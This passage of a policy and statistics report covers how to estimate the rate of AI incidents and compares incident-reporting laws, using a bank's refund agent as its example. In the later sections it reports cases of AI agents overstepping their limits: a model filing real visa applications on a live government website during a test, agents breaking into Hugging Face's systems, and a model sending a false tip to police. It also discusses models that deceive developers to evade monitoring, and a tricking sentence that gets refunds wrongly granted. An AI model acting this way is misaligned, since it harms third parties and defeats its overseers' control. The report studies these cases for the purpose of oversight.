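| **Half of incidents recorded (12 in total)** | 3% | 0.3% |
| **One in 20 recorded (120 in total)** | 30% | 3% |

If no company had more than one incident, between 0.3% and 30% of deployments had a serious incident in their first year.

The data give no reason to prefer 3%, even though it appears twice in the table and lies in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The range shows only which rates are compatible with the bank's assumptions. If the inclusion probability is below 5%, even 30% is too low.

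This range differs from a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty from a limited sample. For example, in 113 of Kumar and colleagues' records, it was debatable whether the AI agent had caused the event or merely been involved. Depending on how they classified those records, the share of agent-caused events with real harm ranged from 27% to 42%. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range, because the new ones would be ambiguous too.

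The bank also has sampling uncertainty. If incidents are independent, six entries are compatible with an expected number from about two to 13. Allowing for this widens the range to roughly 0.1–65%.

### Look for data that would narrow the range

Each of the bank's two unknowns contributes a factor of ten to the range, so learning either one would help equally:

| What the bank learns | Remaining range |
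|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.3–30% |
| There are 1,000 deployments | 1.2–12% |
| Databases record 20% of incidents | 0.75–7.5% |
| Both | 3% |

A vendor can produce a better estimate because it knows its own customers. Suppose the vendor shows the bank a confidential list of all 200 companies that started using its refund agent at least a year ago, and three of them had a serious incident in the first year. The incident rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%. The upper bound has fallen from 30% to 4.3%, while the lower bound has hardly changed. The bank also no longer needs to guess an inclusion probability or the size of the market.

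The list supports this estimate only if it is complete. Suppose the vendor left out 20 former customers, five of whom had quit after a serious incident. The true share of customers with a serious incident would then be eight out of 220, or 3.6%. The risk per year also depends on how long customers used the agent. If the 200 customers had used it for an average of only six months, three incidents in 100 years of combined use would be a rate of about 3% a year.

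Customers may also have kept incidents from the vendor. The bank could check this by calling 20 companies chosen at random from the list, rather than asking the vendor for references.

### When is a clean record good evidence?

When a search finds no failures, statisticians can use the rule of three. If a harm doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

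If each trial has a probability p of harm, the probability of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the rule's upper limit, which is approximately 3/n when n is above about 30. With 300 trials, the limit is 1%. If the true probability were higher than that, the chance of seeing at least one harm would be more than 95%.

Suppose the bank finds 40 catalog entries about refund agents, and none mentions an incident. The rule would give an upper limit of 3/40, or 7.5%. But this assumes that failures were as likely as successes to be cataloged. A vendor that publishes only successes could produce 40 clean entries even if half of its deployments had gone wrong, so 7.5% is not a valid upper limit.

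The bank could meet the conditions with a trial in which the agent handles 300 consecutive refund requests from real customers and staff check each decision before any money moves. If they find no wrongful refunds, the upper limit is 1% per request. The requests must be consecutive because 300 sessions that the vendor picked for a demonstration would be no better evidence than the catalog.

Even a proper trial can miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. If the bank's staff notice only half of wrongful refunds, the upper limit doubles to 2%. If all 300 requests come from one week in March, they can't reveal an error that occurs only when the agent processes year-end fees.

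If the bank handles 200,000 requests a year, a limit of 1% per request still allows up to 2,000 wrongful refunds. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean sessions, which is more than a short trial can provide but feasible if the bank keeps checking after launch.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) uses an error-free sample properly. It describes a database that combines aviation accident records from many countries, in which software had merged 3,441 pairs of records that seemed to describe the same event. A check of 60 randomly chosen pairs found no errors. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the error rate. Kolomiiets reports 6.0%, from an exact calculation with a slightly stricter standard. The limit applies to all 3,441 merges because each had the same chance of being checked.

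Drug regulators use the rule for side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they advise companies to apply it to the people studied in trials rather than rely on voluntary reports. Using trial numbers can make a rare side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high upper limit. The equivalent advice for the bank would be to trust its own 300 sessions over the six database entries, at least for ordinary errors.

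### Can two incident databases reveal what both missed?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and letting them go. If they later catch 80 fish and 20 have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. This method is called capture-recapture. For two lists with n₁ and n₂ entries, of which m are on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

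Suppose one incident database has 60 incidents of some kind, another has 40, and 12 are in both. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The databases contain 88 different incidents between them, so about 112 are in neither. The same numbers also give estimates of the inclusion probabilities, which the bank had to guess. The first database has 12 of the second's 40 incidents, so its inclusion probability is about 30%.

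Health researchers use the method to estimate how many cases a reporting system misses. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* applied it to a sudden muscle weakness in children that can be a sign of polio. In the Italian region of Marche, telephone surveillance found 0.54 cases a year per 100,000 children. Comparing those cases with hospital discharge records gave an estimated rate of 3.84, so the telephone system was finding about 14% of cases.

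This works only if the sources are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. AI incident databases are almost certainly not independent. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and AIM draw on substantially overlapping sources, and Jiao and colleagues note that both, like the AIAAIC Repository, rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting.

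The estimate is too low when the databases share sources. Both columns of the invented example below assume 200 incidents, but in the second, the databases take all their entries from the news, which reports only 100 of the incidents.

| | Independent databases | Databases that share news sources |
|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 200 | 200 |
| Incidents that either database could find | 200 | 100 |
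| Entries in the first database | 60 | 60 |
| Entries in the second database | 40 | 40 |
| Entries in both | 12 | 24 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 100 |

In the second column, capture-recapture correctly estimates that 100 incidents reached the news. The other 100, which did not reach the news, do not affect the estimate, which would be the same if there were 10,000 of them.

An editor who finds a case in one database and adds it to the other creates the same kind of error. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examines similar referrals between services in public health, where researchers use lists from different services to estimate the number of people with drug problems. Statistical models for several lists can allow for some dependence between them, but the paper found that referrals often violate an assumption these models need, which can seriously bias the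 results.

Users can't tell from the output when this happens. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) applied capture-recapture to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, in tests where the true number of actions was known. When the logs lost entries at random, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that a third record couldn't show. With this change, the intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time but were barely wider.

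The real databases also have no published overlap to put into the formula. Allmendinger and colleagues had 9,001 incidents left after merging duplicates. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, and the other 6,129 came only from AIM. The researchers don't report how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM. The formula would give about 38,000 incidents if 500 were, and about 14,600 if 1,500 were.

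Their matching rules would also affect the estimate. They first joined records that cited the same article, since these matches are the easiest to find and the clearest sign of a shared source. They then had a language model group the remaining records, with instructions to keep doubtful pairs apart. This is sensible for a list of incidents, because a wrong merge would erase one, but every missed match reduces m and raises the estimate. Shared sources lower the estimate, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

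Sources that define cases differently are also hard to combine. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a study of French hospital patients, lists six conditions for using two sources, including an identical case definition, the same period and area, and correctly identified duplicates. The AIID and the OECD treat near misses differently, so their databases don't share a case definition unless someone filters them carefully.

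The bank's numbers are also far too small. Suppose four of its six incidents are in the AIID and three are in AIM, so one is in both. The formula gives 4 × 3 / 1 = 12 incidents in total. If that one match were actually two separate events, m would be zero and the formula would give no answer. Chapman's correction, a standard adjustment for small samples, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives nine instead of 12. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* reports the same problem with much longer lists, where little overlap led to a wide confidence interval.

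The 12 incidents match the bottom of the bank's range of 12 to 120. Because the databases share sources, the true number is probably higher, so the calculation doesn't justify lowering the top of the range.

Kolomiiets declined to use capture-recapture for aviation, although the combined database has 279,485 events, because the two global compilations that could have served as a separate list were already part of it. Using capture-recapture well for AI would require a list that doesn't depend on the news, such as customers' complaints to a banking regulator.

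### Decide, or decline to estimate

The bank may not need a precise rate. It expects to save $300,000 a year and estimates that a serious incident would cost $2 million on average, so the agent breaks even at a 15% annual chance of an incident. The original range of 0.3–30% includes this figure, so the bank can't use it to decide. Adding the vendor's list narrows the range to 0.3–4.3%, which puts the expected loss between about $6,000 and $86,000 a year. On these numbers, the bank should go ahead if it could survive losing $2 million.

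This calculation includes only the bank's own losses. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer can't pay the rent as a result, the bank may never learn of that harm, so it needs a separate answer to its customers' question.

If the vendor won't share its list, the bank can limit the damage instead of estimating its probability. It could cap each refund at $50 and the daily total at $5,000. Wrongful refunds would then take more than 20 days to exceed $100,000, which would give staff time to notice them. The caps wouldn't stop an outsider from getting into customers' accounts, so the bank should also prevent the agent from changing email addresses or passwords.

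Declining to give a number is sometimes right. Mengesha and colleagues do so when experts can't agree or when the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100. Each of the bank's inputs spans only a factor of ten, but the resulting estimate spans a factor of exactly 100. Reporting it as "about 3%" in a memo to the bank's board would be misleading.

Mengesha and colleagues, for example, tried to measure AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Verizon, which collects data on security breaches, recorded 117 at large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next. Over the same period, its count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and most of those breaches were at firms of unknown size. The fall from 117 to 50 could easily be due to a change in which organisations contributed data, so the researchers left the trend unclassified.

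### Where the procedure fails

Past records can't rule out a rare disaster that has never happened. Suppose 4,000 companies use refund agents for a year without a catastrophe, and that everyone would have heard if there had been one. By the rule of three, the probability of a catastrophe could still be as high as 0.075% per company per year. If it would cost $10 billion, the expected loss could be as high as $7.5 million per company each year, far more than the agent saves. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't identify new ways for AI to cause harm. To find those, the bank would have to study how the agent works and what it has permission to do.

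**Changing models.** The three incidents among the vendor's 200 customers may have involved an AI model that the vendor has since replaced. The new model could be safer, just as the second version of Epic's sepsis model was more accurate than the first, or it could have a fault that the old one lacked. The bank's 300 sessions tested only one version, so the bank should require the vendor to announce updates and should repeat the trial after each major one.

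The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but deliberate misuse violates that assumption because fraudsters learn from each other. An agent may handle thousands of honest requests correctly until somebody finds a sentence that makes it grant an improper refund and posts it online. The next thousand requests could then all be fraudulent. Exposure is also hard to measure because failed attacks go unreported. Testers who try to trick the agent can find some weaknesses before fraudsters do, but their success rate is not the rate the bank will face.

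**Different deployments.** Suppose 190 of the vendor's 200 customers are retailers and only ten are banks. Criminals may try harder at a bank, where an account is worth more than a retail refund. If all three incidents happened at banks, the rate for banks is 30% rather than 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 7–65%. If none did, the data are still compatible with a rate for banks as high as 26%. Before relying on the 1.5%, the bank should ask the vendor which three customers had the incidents.

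## What must be reported, and what should policymakers and labs add?

The bank's best evidence was the vendor's confidential list of customers and their incidents. None of the main AI reporting laws would make the vendor disclose it. They require companies to report individual incidents, mostly severe ones.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. The first, in Article 55, applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, a group the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

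Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit. The provider must report a serious incident to a national regulator within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if somebody died and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure.

An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

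- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third category includes a credit model that penalises certain postcodes, if the result is unlawful discrimination. A near miss doesn't meet the definition.

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes against the original text. The amendment did not change Article 73 or its start date of August 2026, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules start, Article 73 probably has no systems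 to apply to.

The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a private lender installs a credit model in early 2027 and never redesigns it, the model could therefore stay outside the Act for as long as it runs.

Under the amendment, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office instead of the national regulator, and the Office will forward the information to that regulator. The Act protects confidential information in these reports and doesn't require anyone to publish them. But the AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, including their names and any penalties, so the public may learn about an incident if it leads to a decision.

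### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Frontier developers are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Members of the public can also report these incidents, according to the bill's official digest.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law has four categories of incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that cause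 harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill.

SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider trade secrets and security, according to the text on Counsel Stack. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature a yearly summary, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will combine incidents and leave out names. It may contain little, because so few companies train models large enough to fall under the law.

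New York's RAISE Act starts on the same day. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, as does Illinois's SB 315, but sets a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers will have 72 hours to report and must do so whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

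The reports can be very short. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists four required items: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The New York office couldn't calculate a harm rate from these items because none of them shows how much the model was used.

### The federal government's steps in October 2026

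In September 2026, Mills reported for Axios that the White House's unpublished framework for powerful AI models had no process for public incident reporting. The government changed course in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted real visa applications during a test. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When the form failed to load, the model found the State Department's live website and filed 20 incomplete applications there in May and August, none of which the department processed.

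*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents: the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Congress has not passed a law requiring these disclosures.

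The agencies' definition is much wider than California's. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions and breaks through the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like one. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so a customer who tricks the bank's agent into giving a refund would not cause a control incident. The agencies also want reports of near misses.

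| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | AI Office | No routine publication |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National regulator or AI Office | No routine publication |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly summary |
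| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incident | New York's Department of Financial Services | A yearly report on AI safety |
| Federal practices | Developers, voluntarily | Control incident or near miss | NIST, NSA and CISA | Whatever agencies or companies release |

### Why the thresholds miss important incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

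A reporting threshold based on deaths or huge losses adds little to public knowledge, because people would hear about such events anyway. The deception category covers events the public might not hear about, but to know whether it must report one, a company first has to decide whether a model deceived it and whether the risk of catastrophe rose. As Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reports are supposed to help answer those questions.

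They would instead require a short report about anything unexpected that reveals a safety failure or an advanced ability in a dangerous field, such as biology or hacking. Lawmakers could keep the narrow categories for longer, more expensive disclosures. This design is better because the work of reporting would depend on how much a company has to write, and a company wouldn't need to resolve a difficult legal question before sending one paragraph.

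### Counting deployments as well as incidents

Even perfect incident reporting would supply only the number of harms. Calculating the base rate of harm also requires counting the deployments that caused none. A deployment register makes this possible by listing AI systems in use whether or not they succeed, much as a trial register lists clinical trials.

Under a 2020 executive order, US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, and the 2024 edition listed more than 2,000 uses. Agencies can mark an entry as retired, while none of the 1,302 entries in Google's catalog is marked that way. Researchers should still save each edition of the inventory, because a retired system may disappear from the next one.

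Suppose an inventory lists 200 chatbots, and two years later agencies have retired 30 of them. The retirement rate is 15%, but the share that failed to deliver could be higher or lower. Some agencies may have replaced a good chatbot with a better one, while others may be keeping one that hardly anybody uses. The inventory would be much more useful if agencies had to give a reason for each retirement.

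The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and private companies. It also counts each use once, no matter how many people it affects, so a model that screens a million benefit claims and a search tool for ten lawyers each get one entry.

The AI Act creates a second register, an EU database of high-risk systems. Providers must register a system for uses such as hiring, education and credit before selling it, and public authorities must register as users. Providers must also state whether a system is still on the market, so the database can show withdrawals. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Because registration depends on the postponed high-risk rules, the database can't provide a useful count before December 2027.

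The database's largest gap is that private deployers don't have to register. If 5,000 employers buy the same program for ranking job applicants, the database may contain a single entry. If the program discriminates at 50 of those employers because they set it up badly, the base rate of harm is 1%, but someone using the database would see one system with 50 incidents and couldn't find out that 5,000 employers use it. LUXGEN's customer-service chatbot would probably not appear, because answering questions about cars is not a high-risk use.

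A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it belongs to one of the listed areas, must still register the system in the database. Since the 2026 amendment, the provider no longer has to summarise its reasons or name the countries where the system is available. This saves some paperwork but makes doubtful exemptions harder for outsiders to spot.

### Who should report, and who should investigate

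Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and rail. They identify seven design choices, such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and who learns the reporter's identity. The most important is whether the system exists to help people learn from mistakes or to hold companies responsible. These goals conflict, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report its mistakes voluntarily. Wei and Heim found that few systems attempt both, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

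They also recommend collecting reports from several groups, because no one group sees everything. One study estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed. Knowledge about an AI scribe is also split among several groups. A doctor sees the symptom it invented and the clinic knows what happened to the patient, but only the scribe's provider may know that the model changed the day before.

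*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed a system in which companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals could volunteer others, and members of the public could report anything they had noticed. The AIID already takes reports from the public, but it can't make a company answer questions. Dixon and Frase also want every report to contain the same basic information. American healthcare shows why, since its voluntary systems missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

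An incident report often explains only part of what went wrong, so Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. A September 2026 proposal from GovAI, an AI policy think tank, would similarly require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those that happen while a company is training or testing a model. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix the failure, and show that they had fixed it. The EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

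GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is running it. Without them, the victim of an agent's mistake might not know which company to notify.

These changes would help most with the largest developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this focus is too narrow. New York decides which models to cover partly by how much computing power went into training them. But companies keep finding ways to train capable models with less, and a modest model can do damage if it has access to the right tools. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls.

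They add that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, usually can't see how people use it. Incident reports would therefore have to come from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that turn models into products. Investigators also shouldn't rely on an AI agent's own statements. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods reward models for misleading the people who test them.

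GovAI's plan would produce more detailed accounts of a few companies' failures, while Matias and Zhang's would cover many more deployments. Regulators worried about a catastrophe should probably start with GovAI's. The bank would benefit more from Matias and Zhang's, because the company that sells its refund agent may never have trained a frontier model.

### The case against more reporting

Reporting takes time, often from the engineers who are trying to fix the problem. NIST's slides *Information Sharing Incident Reporting and Incident Response Frontier AI Risks* list deadlines too short for thorough analysis as a common pitfall. Arnold and Llerena propose a brief notice at first and a full report once the emergency is over. Less urgent incidents could go into a periodic report. OpenAI or Google should be able to manage this, but a clinic with ten employees may struggle even with a short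 form. The provider of the clinic's AI scribe could supply most of the information, including the number of appointments.

Short deadlines also don't make detection faster. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. A company with that timetable could still meet California's 15-day limit, which runs from the day the company discovers the incident. Monitoring deserves as much attention from lawmakers as deadlines.

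Companies also worry, with some reason, that a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or show criminals how to repeat an attack. One answer is to share information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others exchange information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, but says it is unclear how they use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs it, also sees a need for wider exchange. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors".

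Sharing reports privately can stop an attack from spreading, but it doesn't help a hospital choose an AI scribe. A regulator could keep the full report confidential and publish a summary without names, as NASA does with pilots' reports. This would work less well for a famous product, since readers could often guess which chatbot had 800 million users. Publishing the type of system, the failure, the harm and the approximate exposure would still give outsiders most of what they need.

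**Liability** is the hardest objection to answer. McGregor argues that companies avoid cataloging harms because plaintiffs can demand the records in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Governments should begin with security incidents, which are politically easier to collect because companies already share information about software flaws.

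Starting with security would be better than collecting nothing, but it would leave out some of the most common harms, because they happen without an attacker. Examples include the AI scribe that invented drug use and a model that wrongly refuses loans.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) see the threat of lawsuits as useful. If companies must document risks and courts can read the documents, the companies have a reason to reduce those risks. Without a duty to document risks, companies' lawyers may advise them not to write anything down. McGregor, by contrast, thinks safety depends on a culture in which people can report mistakes without blame.

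Each is probably right about a different kind of information. An engineer may never write a candid account of a near miss unless the law protects it, but a company will usually have logs of what its agent did. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" rules, which would give companies some protection if they report early and honestly. Such a rule could stop regulators from using an early report against the company that sent it, but let victims obtain the original logs. Like the protection for pilots, it should not cover crimes or deliberate violations.

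The last objection, that regulators would receive too many trivial reports, is partly right. AI companies and researchers were already investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents in September 2026. If companies filed 30,000 short reports a year and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time jobs. A national regulator could manage that, but it couldn't investigate every case, so it would need to sort reports by severity and novelty and drop categories it no longer learns from. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena recommend letting regulators adjust the rules.

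### Should governments act on incomplete records?

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence of harm before adopting new AI rules can prevent that evidence from appearing, since companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. They are replying to the many opponents of new rules who say the evidence is too weak, and they compare some calls for more research with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation by emphasising scientific doubt.

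Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a company may do, for example by banning unsupervised refund agents, while process rules govern how it operates, for example by requiring it to record refunds and errors. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules, including model registration, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

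The work that Casper and colleagues criticize includes *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. It argues that "highly committal" policies should depend on risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues call its milestones too vague to use and object that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies. The conflict of interest is a fair reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

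In practice, the two groups agree on a lot. Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues note that it gave regulators no particular role in them. In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should help produce evidence as well as use it. The two groups still disagree, mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what companies can do.

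The weaknesses of both records support Casper and colleagues' position on reporting rules. A legislator who finds no entries about discriminatory credit models can't conclude that such harms are rare, because they seldom reach a database. A record of success can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

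But incomplete records are just as weak a basis for claiming that a product is dangerous. A jump from five to 15 database entries about AI scribes wouldn't justify a ban, since the risk per appointment might have halved. Casper and colleagues underestimate the burden of process rules when they call the downside of registration "practically negligible". That may be true for a few large developers, but it wouldn't be if every small business with a chatbot had to register. Governments should therefore start with providers and with uses that can seriously hurt people.

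### What to add to the records

Policymakers could fill five gaps:

- Require short reports of near misses and of incidents during internal testing, which laws based on harm leave out.
- Ask for exposure in every report, such as appointments or refunds per month, because incident counts alone can't give a harm rate.
- Keep retired systems in deployment registers and record why they ended. Otherwise, failures to deliver leave no trace.
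- Give an independent body the power to obtain logs, since news articles rarely explain why an AI system failed.
- Publish summaries without names, so that buyers and researchers can learn from reports that now stay with regulators.

AI labs don't need to wait for a law to do the following:

- List every customer deployment when it starts, and keep those that customers abandon. A success catalog can't supply this total.
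- Publish error rates for specific uses, based on a random sample of real use. Tests that a company designs to provoke failures don't show how often they happen.
- Save the relevant logs as soon as someone reports a possible harm, before routine deletion removes the evidence.
- Tell deployers when a model changes, so that a hospital can connect a rise in errors to an update.
- Put dates on success stories and mark the deployments that have ended, because catalogs rarely show how long a success lasted.
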